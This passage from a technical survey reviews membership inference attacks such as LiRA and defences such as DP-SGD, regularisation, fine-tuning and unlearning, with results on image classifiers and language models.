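| 2 | 88.1% | 0.74% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 5.5% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

An ε of 4 therefore gives better protection than the 98% suggests. An attacker could reach that accuracy only by accepting an FPR of about 1.8%. At 0.1% FPR, the attacker would identify a given member at most 5.5% of the time. At ε = 8, even this guaranteed protection is almost gone.

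### How DP-SGD works

DP-SGD is the usual way to train a network with differential privacy. It changes each step of stochastic gradient descent as follows:

1. Calculate the gradient for each image in the batch separately.
2. If a gradient is longer than a fixed limit, shorten it to that limit. This is called clipping.
3. Add the gradients together, add random noise, and update the parameters.

The noise makes it hard to tell whether any one clipped gradient was in the sum. Each step leaks a little more information, so ε grows during training. A strong guarantee requires a lot of noise, which makes the network less accurate.

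Researchers who propose other defences usually say theirs are more accurate than DP-SGD. Aerni and colleagues point out that none of the five original evaluations included a DP-SGD model with more than 80% test accuracy on CIFAR-10. Those evaluations used basic versions of DP-SGD with enough noise for a moderate guarantee, such as ε = 8. The other defences offered no guarantee, so the evaluations held DP-SGD to a higher standard.

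They therefore tuned DP-SGD for accuracy and ignored ε. They used a WRN-16-4 with several known improvements, such as averaging the parameters over recent steps. They also replaced batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs using the whole batch and so mixes information between images. To test the defence, they ran LiRA on three kinds of canary (mislabelled images, ImageNet pictures and plain single-colour images) and reported the worst result.

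| DP-SGD version | Test accuracy | Ordinary images | Canaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium accuracy (ε above 3,000) | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| High accuracy (ε above 100 million) | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| Very high accuracy | 91.8% | 4.8% | 63.2% |

The medium version is slightly more accurate than HAMP and leaks about a tenth as much on canaries. The high-accuracy version leaks less than any of the five defences and is more accurate than all but SELENA and data-free distillation.

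### Why it worked without a guarantee

An ε of 3,000 provides no meaningful privacy guarantee, since e^3,000 has more than 1,300 digits. But ε is only an upper limit on leakage. It covers the worst case, in which the attacker sees every noisy update and the training set is designed to make the attack as easy as possible. The attackers in these experiments saw only the final model, which was trained on ordinary photographs.

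Clipping probably accounts for much of the benefit. A mislabelled image has a high loss, and so usually a large gradient. If its gradient is 20 times as large as a typical image's, it has 20 times as much influence on the parameters in ordinary training, which is how the network comes to memorise it. If clipping reduces both gradients to the same size, the mislabelled image has no more influence than the typical one, and a modest amount of noise can hide much of what remains. The other defences don't limit the influence of individual images in this way. RelaxLoss, for example, controls the average loss of a batch, which can stay at its target while the network memorises one image in the batch.

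This explanation is plausible but unproven. Aerni and colleagues call for a theory of how DP-SGD behaves on natural data, because the existing analysis is exact only for worst cases.

DP-SGD's advantage ends at about 91% test accuracy. Raising accuracy by another 0.7 points increased the TPR on canaries more than sixfold, to 63.2%. SELENA was more accurate than this version and leaked less. The undefended network was more accurate than either, at 94.1%, but leaked every canary. One possible reason, based on Feldman's argument, is that the network may have to memorise rare images to gain the last few points of accuracy. That would make the trade-off partly unavoidable, at least without extra public data for pretraining.

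The regularised ResNet-18 from Jebreel and Sánchez's retest is an obvious candidate for the same canary test, which would require only 64 models. Its TPR at 0.1% FPR is 2.72% across the whole dataset. HAMP and RelaxLoss had similar results on ordinary images but 28.5% and 74.1% on canaries, so a low average is not evidence that regularisation protects the most exposed images.

### Newer tests of defences

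Later work has mostly accepted the criticism. *Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project* (2025) accepts that evaluations should focus on vulnerable records and that well-tuned DP-SGD is a reasonable defence. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) uses the same design of 500 canaries and 64 models and extends it to CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10.

Dataset-wide scores are still common, however. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) compared defences on a CIFAR-10 DenseNet with 99.97% training accuracy and 87.91% test accuracy. Differential privacy with ε = 4.95 did best, cutting the attack's AUC from 60.3% to 50.0%. In *Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks* (2025), eight existing attacks on a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 with DP-SGD had TPRs of at most 0.16% at 0.1% FPR. These results are consistent with the earlier finding that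 DP-SGD greatly reduces average leakage, but they don't measure leakage from the most exposed images.

*A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* tested DP-SGD with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. The DP-SGD model had 95.7% training accuracy and 67.7% test accuracy.

| Attack | Balanced accuracy, ordinary training | Balanced accuracy, DP-SGD | TPR at 0.1% FPR, DP-SGD |
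|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA | 74.2% | 52.0% | 0.00% |
| Confidence threshold for each class | 81.9% | 70.3% | 3.06% |

The DP-SGD model still leaked membership information. Its accuracy gap was 28 points, enough for the simple correctness attack to reach 64%. LiRA found almost no leakage, but this reflects a failure of the attack. The framework trains only five shadow models for attacks that need them, far fewer than LiRA needs to work well, while the confidence thresholds were set using the true membership labels.

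Aerni and colleagues used 63 shadow models, so their version of LiRA was much stronger. They adapted their attacks to HAMP and the self-supervised defence, but ran only standard LiRA against DP-SGD because they knew of no better attack on the final model. Their DP-SGD figures are therefore the most likely to rise if someone finds a better attack, and with an ε in the thousands, the formal privacy guarantee is too weak to rule that out.

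The best canary for DP-SGD is also uncertain. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) blended blank images with mislabelled ones in five steps and used an attack to estimate the smallest ε consistent with the results. On CIFAR-10, without the extra defence the paper evaluates, the estimate was 0.46 for a blank image, 0.30 for an even blend and 0.73 for a fully mislabelled image. On MNIST, it stayed between 2.45 and 2.50. Mislabelled images were not reliably much stronger canaries than blank ones in these tests, which supports trying several kinds and reporting the worst result.

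Another approach is to calibrate the noise against membership inference, as *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD* did for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The paper calculated upper confidence limits on balanced accuracy of 53.4% for its attack on a mislabelled cat and 52.9% for its attack on an artificial image. These limits cover only those two attacks and images, but they concern individual images, as the argument for canaries requires.

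### Deleting images after training

Defences work during training or when someone queries the model, but a person may also ask a developer to remove their data from a model that has already been trained. The certain way to comply is to delete the data and retrain from scratch, which takes a lot of computation for a large model. Unlearning methods instead try to change the existing model so that it behaves as if the deleted examples, known as the forget set, had never been in the training data.

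Researchers judge unlearning methods by comparing them with retraining without the forget set. Because training is random, retraining can produce many different models, so unlearning succeeds if the models it produces are indistinguishable, as a group, from the retrained ones. Some methods guarantee this. For example, a developer can split the data into parts, train a separate model on each and combine their predictions, so that deleting an image requires retraining only one model. Most methods that need less computation offer no guarantee, and researchers test them with membership inference attacks.

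After unlearning, the model should perform on the deleted images as it would if it had been retrained without them. A retrained model still classifies most ordinary pictures of dogs correctly, whether or not the developer removed them from the training data. If unlearning leaves the model unusually bad at one of these pictures, an attacker can tell that it was deleted.

### An attack fitted to each deleted image

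Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* that earlier tests had overestimated how well unlearning works, because the usual attacks apply one rule to all images. A single loss threshold underestimates leakage for much the same reason. The researchers adapted LiRA to compare each image's score in models that trained on the image and then unlearned it with its score in models that never trained on it.

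They trained 256 ResNet-18 models on random halves of CIFAR-10. From each model they made 40 unlearned versions, removing 200 random dog pictures each time, which gave 10,240 models. Half served as shadow models and half as targets. For every dog picture, 128 shadow models had unlearned it and 128 had never trained on it.

Before unlearning, both the adapted LiRA and the best of the usual attacks had a balanced accuracy of over 78%. Two unlearning methods did best:

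- SCRUB alternates between pushing the model's predictions on the forget set away from the original model's, and keeping its predictions on the remaining images the same.
- A sparsity method continues training on the remaining images with a penalty that pushes many parameters towards zero.

Against these two, the adapted LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times that of the usual attack, even though it used none of the target's own membership labels and the usual attack trained on half of them. The usual attack fell below 55%, which on its own would make these two look almost completely successful.

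The models trained on 25,000 images with no data augmentation, as in earlier unlearning studies, so they averaged only 73% test accuracy. Models trained this way overfit badly, which made these images easier to attack before unlearning than they would be in a well-trained model. The comparison between the two attacks is still fair because both targeted the same models.

### Why some deleted images stay exposed

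Unlearning methods usually stop based on an average. SCRUB stops when accuracy on the forget set is close to accuracy on similar images from outside the training set. For example, a forget set might contain two dog pictures, a plain one and a strange one. Models that never trained on them have a loss of 0.1 on the plain picture and 3 on the strange one. If unlearning stops with losses of 1.5 and 1.6, the average is 1.55, the same as for those models, so the method appears to have worked perfectly. But the plain dog's loss is far too high and the strange dog's is too low, and an attacker who knows the normal values can spot both.

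Hayes and colleagues found that every unlearning method they tested made some of the deleted images easier to detect than before. In an experiment with a language model, they stopped unlearning each example once its loss was high enough, but the losses of many examples kept rising because unlearning the others still affected them.

Deleting some people's images can also make other people's images easier to identify as training data. This happened to more than half of the remaining images after SCRUB or the sparsity method, and to nearly 70% after NegGrad+. These methods continue to train on the remaining images, which probably makes the model memorise them further. This extra training distinguishes the result from the similar privacy onion effect, in which deleting exposed images and retraining left others more exposed.

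Chance also affects whether the attack detects a deleted image. The researchers took one deleted image that was easy to detect and made 100 target models that differed only in the order of the training data. On average, the attack estimated a probability above 90% that the image had been in the training set, but for ten of the models it wrongly classified the image as never having been there. A developer who used the attack to check the deletion on one of those ten would think it had worked.

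Even the adapted attack can miss leakage. It assumes that scores follow a bell curve, and unlearning can produce scores that don't. For one CIFAR-10 image with a skewed score distribution, the attack was right 50.1% of the time, compared with 55.6% for a version that made no assumption about the distribution's shape.

### Rankings that depend on the attack

Weak attacks might still show which unlearning method is best, even if they exaggerate how well unlearning works. Hayes and colleagues found some support for this, since their two attacks ranked the methods similarly. The unlearning tests in *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* give less reason for confidence. They used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 to compare two methods, SalUn and SFR-on, removing either one whole class or a random 5%, 10% or 50% of the training images.

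The researchers built each attack on a retrained model, applied it to the unlearned models, and measured how far its accuracy changed. A smaller change means the unlearned model is closer to the retrained one. Under most of the strongest attacks, SFR-on was closer when the forget set was one class or 5% or 10% of the images, and SalUn was closer at 50%. Under other attacks the order reversed. A team could therefore make its new method look better, perhaps unintentionally, by its choice of attack.

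A separate check tested whether each attack could identify the deleted images as members of the original model and non-members of the retrained one. With 5% of the images deleted, LiRA was right 97.4% of the time on the original model but only 30.5% of the time on the retrained one. It labelled about 70% of the deleted images as members of a model that had never trained on them, so in that form it would have wrongly indicated that a perfect deletion had failed. An attack built only from known non-members was right 100% of the time on the original model and 76.6% of the time on the retrained one.

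The CIFAR-100 tests compare average accuracies, so a method could match the retrained model on average while leaving particular images exposed, as in the example of the two dogs. The adapted LiRA can find those images, but it needs many models that have gone through the same unlearning procedure. Producing them is practical for a network the size of ResNet-18, but usually not for one that takes too much compute to retrain even once, which is where developers most need unlearning.

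## Whether the results carry over to other image data and pretrained networks

Most of the attacks described so far targeted networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. In practice, a developer may use different images, a larger network, or a network pretrained on millions of images. Each of these changes affects leakage, but many studies make two of them at once, so separating their effects takes some care.

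### Other datasets

Changing the dataset alone can change leakage more than thirtyfold. Jebreel and Sánchez trained ResNet-18 on GTSRB, which contains 51,839 photographs of traffic signs in 43 classes, and attacked it with LiRA as they had their CIFAR-10 models. At a 0.1% FPR, the attack found 0.27% of members, compared with 10.27% for the CIFAR-10 baseline. With about 25,900 members and as many non-members, it correctly identified 71 members and wrongly flagged 26 non-members.

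Stronger regularisation cannot explain this, because the traffic-sign network was trained without cutout, while the CIFAR-10 baseline used it. A more likely reason is that every stop sign has the same design, so a network trained on some of them can recognise the rest, and memorising any one photograph would help it little.

CIFAR-100 is at the other extreme. Carlini and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet on half of it, to 100% training accuracy and 60% test accuracy. LiRA identified 27.6% of members at a 0.1% FPR and 11.2% at 0.001%, compared with 8.4% and 2.2% on CIFAR-10. Jebreel and Sánchez measured 15.8% at a 0.1% FPR on their CIFAR-100 baseline. Their network had a smaller gap between training and test accuracy, which may account for some of the difference.

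The next table gives their results beyond CIFAR-10, using the version of LiRA that estimates a separate spread for each image.

| Dataset and version | Network | Training / test accuracy | Loss ratio | TPR at 0.1% FPR | TPR at 0.001% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, baseline | Wide ResNet | 96.75% / 69.30% | 10.16 | 15.79% | 4.62% |
| CIFAR-100, regularised | Wide ResNet | 79.75% / 68.24% | 1.50 | 3.10% | 0.35% |
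| CIFAR-100, fine-tuned | EfficientNet-V2 | 92.71% / 83.56% | 1.84 | 2.37% | 0.27% |
| GTSRB, baseline | ResNet-18 | 99.30% / 98.69% | 1.37 | 0.27% | 0.04% |
| GTSRB, fine-tuned | EfficientNet-V2 | 99.29% / 98.94% | 1.01 | 0.11% | 0.01% |

Regularisation cut the leakage on CIFAR-100 fivefold, but the evidence that it did so without harming the classifier was weaker than on CIFAR-10. Test accuracy fell by one point and training accuracy fell to 80%, so some of the protection probably came from fitting the training images less completely.

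The gap between training and test accuracy does not correctly rank the datasets by membership leakage. Carlini and colleagues' ImageNet models had almost as large a gap as their CIFAR-100 models, yet CIFAR-100 leaked the most at low false positive rates and ImageNet leaked less than CIFAR-10. The ImageNet models also used a different architecture, ResNet-50, and were trained on larger images.

The number of training images per class explains only part of this order. Half of CIFAR-100 has 250 images per class, half of ImageNet has more than 500, and half of CIFAR-10 has 2,500. If fewer images per class always meant more leakage, ImageNet would leak less than CIFAR-100 and more than CIFAR-10. It does leak less than CIFAR-100, but not more than CIFAR-10.

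Membership leakage also depends on how the same images are divided into classes. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning*, by Ding Chen and colleagues, trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with its usual 100 classes and again with the 20 broader classes that group them. With the broader classes, test accuracy rose from 62.3% to 74.6%, and LiRA's TPR at 0.1% FPR fell from 2.50% to 0.46%. Chen and colleagues suggest that fewer outputs give the attacker less information. Each broader class also has five times as many images, which makes memorising any one image less useful.

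*What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) found that the average memorisation score and the share of images scoring above 0.25 also rose with the number of classes. The same trend appeared on Tiny ImageNet, which has larger images and more classes than CIFAR-100.

### Why simple thresholds beat LiRA in one comparison

Chen and colleagues ran a wide range of attacks on several datasets and networks, and their results seem to contradict the case for LiRA. In most of their tests, the best attack simply compared the target's confidence, or a closely related measure, with a threshold set separately for each class.

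The next table compares LiRA with the confidence threshold. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Swin is a transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and learns which patches to relate to one another. It was pretrained on ImageNet, while the other networks were trained from scratch.

| Dataset and network | Training / test accuracy | Balanced accuracy: LiRA | Balanced accuracy: confidence | TPR at 0.1% FPR: LiRA | TPR at 0.1% FPR: confidence |
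|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 99.97% / 89.06% | 56.2% or 59.2% | 66.2% | 1.38% | 0.36% |
| CIFAR-100 with 20 classes, ResNet-18 | 99.96% / 74.58% | 67.6% | 74.6% | 0.46% | 0.33% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 99.98% / 62.34% | 74.2% | 81.9% | 2.50% | 8.68% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 99.98% / 61.94% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 1.26% | 7.82% |
| CIFAR-100, 4-layer convolutional network | 64.06% / 47.82% | 63.7% | 65.1% | 0.52% | 3.20% |
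| CIFAR-100, Swin | 98.85% / 85.30% | 64.1% | 67.8% | 0.86% | 2.16% |
| ImageNet-100, WRN-28-2 | 80.90% / 76.40% | 60.3% | 62.9% | 0.36% | 6.24% |

The first row has two figures for LiRA because the paper gives 56.19% in one table and 59.19% in another for what appears to be the same test. One is probably a misprint, and both are well below the 66.2% for the confidence threshold.

LiRA was badly handicapped in these tests because it had only five shadow models, all trained on images that the target had not used. For the target's members, the attack therefore had no IN models and only five scores from which to estimate how much the OUT models vary.

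The confidence threshold, by contrast, benefited greatly from the true membership labels, which were used to choose each attack's settings in the table. LiRA has only one threshold to set this way, but the confidence attack has 100 on a 100-class dataset. When Chen and colleagues used shadow models to choose both attacks' settings instead, the confidence threshold's balanced accuracy on ImageNet-100 fell from 62.9% to 56.0%, while LiRA's barely changed, at 59.7%. The confidence threshold stayed ahead on CIFAR-10 (60.7% to 52.8%) and CIFAR-100 (80.3% to 67.5%), so the labels explain only part of its lead.

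Fitting a threshold to each class can also make an attack look better than it is at a low FPR. Suppose a class has 50 known non-members, and the attacker sets the threshold just above the highest-scoring one, so that none of them is a false positive. Even if the model leaked nothing, each member would have a 1 in 51 chance of scoring higher than all 50 non-members, so the attack would seem to find about 2% of members. With 500 non-members in the class, it would seem to find 0.2%. This may be why the confidence threshold leads at 0.1% FPR only on the datasets with 100 classes.

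Carlini and colleagues had already tested an attack of this kind, with a separate threshold for each class, on their CIFAR-100 models. It had a balanced accuracy of 77.3% and found 1.4% of members at a 0.1% FPR. LiRA, with 256 shadow models, had a balanced accuracy of 82.6% and found 27.6% of members at the same FPR. Chen and colleagues' advice to use confidence thresholds is therefore reasonable for an auditor who can train only a few models, but it is not evidence that LiRA stops working on other datasets.

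The two attacks' accuracy figures are still useful for comparing targets, since each attack had the same handicap on all of them. Both attacks did best on the CIFAR-100 networks with the largest accuracy gaps. Giving 10% of the CIFAR-100 training images random labels widened the ResNet-18's gap from 38 to 51 points and raised LiRA's balanced accuracy from 74.2% to 78.9%.

### Larger networks

Carlini and colleagues found that wider networks leaked more on CIFAR-10. Depth seems to matter less. On CIFAR-100, Chen and colleagues' ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers had test accuracies between 60.9% and 62.3%, and the LiRA attack's balanced accuracy was between 74.2% and 75.1%. But balanced accuracy measures average leakage, and the attack was weakened, so the comparison could easily miss a change in the most exposed images.

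Lukasik, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023), in *What do larger image classifiers memorise?*, measured such changes directly by estimating Feldman's memorisation score for every training image in networks of several sizes. They trained 400 networks of each size, each on a random 70% sample of the data. Their CIFAR-100 networks ranged from ResNet-8 to ResNet-110, all from the thin series, which has far fewer parameters than ResNet-18.

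The average memorisation score rose with network depth up to ResNet-20, then fell slightly. Up to ResNet-20, accuracy rose faster on the training images than on images left out of training. In deeper networks, training accuracy was close to 100%, so only accuracy on the left-out images could rise much further. On ImageNet, where Lukasik and colleagues used networks designed for phones, training accuracy never reached 100%, and the average score kept rising as the networks grew.

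The small change in the average concealed larger changes in individual images. In bigger networks, more images had scores near 0 and more had scores near 1. The same split appeared on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. Lukasik and colleagues sorted the CIFAR-100 images by how their scores changed with network size, ignoring changes smaller than 0.1:

| Change in memorisation score as the network grows | Share of CIFAR-100 images |
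|---|---|
| Little change | 39.5% |
| Increases | 29.8% |
| Increases, then decreases | 18.7% |
| Decreases | 10.5% |
| Other | 1.6% |

These counts do not support the claim in the paper's abstract that larger networks memorise most images less. The images whose scores rose were often mislabelled or showed more than one thing, such as a sunflower with a bee on it. A small network may never fit such a picture, which a large one fits only by memorising it.

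This helps reconcile the fall in average memorisation with Carlini and colleagues' result. A larger network can recognise more ordinary images without training on them, while memorising unusual ones more completely. An attack at a low FPR mostly identifies unusual training images, so its success can rise while average memorisation falls.

*Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* reports that networks with more parameters also had a higher capacity for memorisation when trained without labels. Lukasik and colleagues found that a small network memorised less if it learned to copy the outputs of a large one. When a ResNet-32 copied a ResNet-110, 97% of the images it memorised less were ones whose memorisation scores rise with network size. Test accuracy also rose. Copying is still not a reliable defence, because Aerni and colleagues identified 72% of their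 mislabelled canaries in a model trained by another form of copying.

### Starting from a pretrained network

Developers with few images often fine-tune a network pretrained on a large public dataset. The privacy risk is then usually to the people in the private dataset used for fine-tuning.

Chen and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 trained from scratch with one pretrained on ImageNet. The figures are balanced accuracies. The quantile attack uses each image's appearance to predict a separate threshold for it.

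| Attack | CIFAR-100, from scratch | CIFAR-100, fine-tuned | CIFAR-10, from scratch | CIFAR-10, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA | 74.5% | 59.9% | 57.6% | 58.1% |
| Confidence threshold | 82.2% | 58.2% | 60.2% | 51.2% |
| Quantile | 81.1% | 72.6% | 60.1% | 58.7% |

They conclude that fine-tuned models are consistently harder to attack, and suggest that fine-tuning changes the parameters in smaller steps, so the network learns less from each image. On CIFAR-100, the results of all three attacks support the conclusion, although the quantile attack remained well above chance. On CIFAR-10, LiRA's balanced accuracy did not fall with fine-tuning. Its TPR at 0.1% FPR fell from 0.96% to 0.24%, but both figures are low because the attack used only five shadow models.

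Jebreel and Sánchez's stronger version of LiRA gives firmer evidence of a reduction in leakage. On CIFAR-100, their fine-tuned network leaked less than a sixth as much as the baseline, and its test accuracy was 14 points higher. Much of the reduction in leakage came from regularisation, since the regularised Wide ResNet leaked only slightly more than the fine-tuned network.

The number of layers that change during fine-tuning may also affect leakage. *Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning in the Wild* (2020) found that attacks became weaker when the developer froze more pretrained layers. It also found that the fine-tuned model did not reveal which examples the original network had trained on. These results predate LiRA, so they do not rule out that an attack could confidently identify a few examples.

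Bai, Pradhan and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning*, reached a different conclusion about freezing. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 in three ways: training only a new final layer, training that layer plus small adjustments throughout the network, and training the whole network. They report that the strongest attacks worked about as well against all three, and they advise developers to choose the most accurate method.

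Their results for the smallest training sets do not fit that advice. With 16 images per class, LiRA's median TPR at 0.1% FPR was 51% when only the final layer was trained, 73% with the small adjustments, and 98% when the whole network was trained. Each median comes from five runs, and the final-layer result varied widely. Even so, a developer with 160 sensitive images should not assume that the choice of which parameters to train has no effect on leakage.

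### How leakage falls as each class grows

The clearest numerical relation in this research is between vulnerability to membership inference and the number of training images per class. *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning*, by Marlon Tobaben, Hibiki Ito and colleagues, derived it for a simple classifier and then tested it on fine-tuned networks.

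The simple classifier averages the S training examples of each class and assigns a new example to the class with the most similar average. Including one particular example moves its class average by an amount proportional to 1/S, while the random choice of the other examples moves it by an amount proportional to 1/√S. The attacker has to detect the first movement against the second, and their ratio is proportional to 1/√S. For large S, the attack's advantage over guessing, TPR − FPR, shrinks at the same rate, so four times as many examples per class should halve it.

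To test this, Tobaben and colleagues took a large vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, trained only a new final layer on various datasets, and ran LiRA with 256 shadow models. They then fitted the equation

log(TPR − FPR) = a × log S + b × log C + c,

where C is the number of classes. The theory predicts a = −0.5, and the fitted value was close to that at the higher false positive rates. At a 0.1% FPR, the equation explained 93% of the variation in the transformer results. The same equation, without refitting, explained 79% of the variation for a pretrained ResNet-50. Leakage also rose with the number of classes, though less regularly.

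Bai and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the earlier study, repeated the experiment on the same kind of transformer using 64 shadow models. The table gives LiRA's median TPR at a 0.1% FPR. PatchCamelyon consists of small tissue images from pathology slides, which the network classifies by whether they contain a tumour.

| Images per class | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | PatchCamelyon |
|---|---|---|---|
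| 8 | – | 84% | – |
| 32 | – | 39% | – |
| 128 | 6% | 21% | – |
| 256 | 6% | 11% | 6% |
| 1,024 | 3% | – | 2% |
| 2,048 | 2% | – | 2% |
| 4,096 | – | – | 1% |
| 16,384 | – | – | under 0.5% |

The figures at the top are rough because eight images per class make a training set of only 800, too few to measure an FPR of 0.1% well. The relation fits closely at a 10% FPR, where there are more false positives to count. Increasing the number of CIFAR-100 images per class from 64 to 256 lowered the TPR from 68% to 39%, which halves the advantage (TPR minus FPR) from 58 points to 29.

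The equation underestimated the leakage from Carlini and colleagues' models, which they had trained from scratch. Tobaben and colleagues suggest this happened because training from scratch fits every parameter to the private images, and because Carlini and colleagues also queried altered copies of each image. They add that the relation may not hold at all for large networks trained from scratch. The equation is therefore not a safe way to predict leakage from an ordinary ResNet-18.

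#### The most exposed tissue images

The relation also describes most images better than the worst case. Tobaben and colleagues used 257 models to measure LiRA's success on each PatchCamelyon image separately. The slope a was between −0.48 and −0.57 for three quantiles of the images, ranked by exposure, but −0.27 for the single most exposed image. At that slope, four times as many images per class would lower the attack's advantage on that image by less than a third.

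They calculated how many images per class a two-class dataset would need before LiRA did no better than differential privacy with ε = 1 would allow. At a 10% FPR, it would need 160 per class for the average image and about 7 million for the most exposed one. The second figure is extrapolated far beyond the available data, and keeping one attack within the limit does not guarantee privacy. Even so, such a large difference in medical images supports testing the most exposed images separately.

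A large dataset may not hinder a better-informed attacker. Bai and colleagues also tested an attack in which the attacker has the model's parameters and every training image except the one in question. With 256 tissue images per class, this attack found 13% of members at a 10% FPR, compared with 29% for LiRA. With 16,384 per class, it found 17% and LiRA 11%. The results varied a good deal between runs, and few outsiders would have nearly the whole training set. But a hospital that relied on LiRA to show that a large dataset had made its model safe could miss this leakage.

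### Which findings keep their direction and which keep their size

The failure of the single loss threshold carries over most clearly. On Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-100 models, its balanced accuracy was 78.0%, much higher than on CIFAR-10, yet it still found 0.0% of members at a 0.1% FPR. On Jebreel and Sánchez's traffic signs, it found 0.1% of members at the same FPR, which is no better than guessing. Regularisation reduced leakage on both CIFAR datasets, and fine-tuning usually reduced it on every dataset, but the size of the reduction depended on the attack.

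Some CIFAR-10 findings did not carry over to pretrained networks, even in direction. Querying mirrored and shifted copies of an image raised LiRA's TPR by half on networks trained from scratch, but Bai and colleagues found almost no benefit when only the final layer of a pretrained network was trained. They also found that RMIA, which had beaten LiRA on CIFAR-10 with few reference models, did not beat it on the fine-tuned networks they used to compare different numbers of models.

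Few effects were of similar size across datasets. Regularisation came closest, cutting LiRA's TPR at 0.1% FPR by a factor of 3.8 on CIFAR-10 and 5.1 on CIFAR-100. Combining regularisation with fine-tuning had a much less consistent effect, cutting the TPR by a factor of 20 on CIFAR-10, 6.7 on CIFAR-100 and 2.5 on traffic signs. LiRA gained little from more than about 64 shadow models, both in from-scratch training on CIFAR-10 and in fine-tuning.

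The amount of leakage varied most. At a 0.1% FPR, LiRA's TPR against ordinary networks trained from scratch ranged from 0.27% on traffic signs to 27.6% on CIFAR-100. Developers can reasonably use CIFAR-10 results to choose which defences to try first, but they have to measure leakage on the network and images they will use.

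## Whether the results carry over to language and image-generating models

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Its loss on a text is the cross-entropy averaged over all the tokens, and an attacker can use this loss much as they would use an image classifier's.

Large language models differ from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 in several ways that affect leakage. A developer may train on each text only once, whereas a CIFAR-10 model often trains on each image 100 times or more. The training set may contain trillions of tokens, and many texts share passages, so it is not always clear what counts as a member. LiRA usually uses 256 additional models, but training even one more model of the same size may cost too much.

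### LiRA on a small language model

Carlini and colleagues included one language model in their original tests of LiRA. They split WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia text, into a million sentences and trained a small GPT-2 model on half of them for 20 epochs. The table compares the results with those on CIFAR-10, using 256 shadow models for the attacks that need them.

| Attack | Balanced accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Balanced accuracy, text | TPR at 0.1% FPR, CIFAR-10 | TPR at 0.1% FPR, text |
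|---|---|---|---|---|
| One loss threshold | 59.4% | 50.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Loss compared with the average OUT loss | 59.1% | 65.4% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| Loss compared with the midpoint of the IN and OUT averages | 56.3% | 65.7% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| LiRA, online | 63.8% | 65.6% | 8.4% | 1.4% |

LiRA's average success was slightly higher on text than on CIFAR-10, but at a 0.1% false-positive rate the share of members it found was only a sixth as large. The language model leaked a little about many sentences, and an attacker could confidently identify few of them as training data.

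On text, the single loss threshold did no better than guessing, so the attacks succeeded only by comparing each sentence's loss with its usual loss. LiRA's other refinements added little. Part of LiRA's advantage on CIFAR-10 came from testing mirrored and shifted copies of each image, which have no obvious equivalent for a sentence.

Twenty epochs is also far more repetition than large language models usually get in training, so this experiment provides little evidence about models that train on each text once.

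### Thousands of reference models

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested LiRA under more realistic conditions in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*. They trained more than 4,000 reference models (also called shadow models), each with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters.

The training texts came from C4, a large collection of web pages. Each model trained on a random half of a fixed pool, as on CIFAR-10, but the largest pool held about 100 million texts. Most experiments used 128 reference models. In a test on a 140-million-parameter model, increasing the number of IN models from 128 to 256 raised the AUC by only 0.2%.

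The researchers first trained each model for one epoch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio commonly used to make the best use of a fixed amount of computation.

| Parameters | LiRA's AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 59.2% |
| 85 million | 69.9% |
| 140 million | 67.8% |
| 302 million | 68.9% |
| 489 million | 54.7% |
| 604 million | 65.4% |
| 1,018 million | 55.3% |

The attack did better than guessing at every model size but never reached an AUC of 70%. In another experiment with a different learning rate (the size of the training steps), the AUC for a 140-million-parameter model after one epoch was 57.3%, more than ten points lower than in the table. The uneven differences between the table's rows may therefore have little to do with model size.

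A better-controlled test trained every model on about 8.3 million texts and repeated each attack 16 times. The attacks' true positive rate rose steadily with model size, consistent with the finding that wider networks leak more on CIFAR-10.

#### Repetition and the amount of data

Repeating the training texts increased average leakage. Training a 44-million-parameter model once on its full training set gave an AUC of 62.0%, and training it twice on half of that set gave 74.4%. With ten epochs, the AUC for the 140-million-parameter model rose from 57.3% to 79.7%. At the lowest false positive rates, however, the later versions sometimes had a lower TPR than the earlier ones, which the AUC alone does not show.

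More training data did not always reduce leakage. Among 140-million-parameter models trained for one epoch on 50,000 to 10 million texts, the AUC peaked at 75.3% with about a million texts and was below 70% at both ends of that range. A model trained for one epoch on 50,000 texts probably learns too little to reveal much about them.

#### Decisions on single texts

Hayes and colleagues also tested whether the attack's decision about a text stayed the same each time they retrained the target model. They trained 127 models, each with 302 million parameters, on the same set of about 500,000 texts, changing only the order of the training batches, and attacked them all using the same reference models.

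The AUC was stable, at 75.2% with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, but decisions on individual texts were not. At a 2% FPR, the decisions on 18.4% of members were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips, with the attack flagging each of these texts in between 52 and 75 of the 127 models. At a 0.1% FPR, about 15% of the correct identifications were of texts like these.

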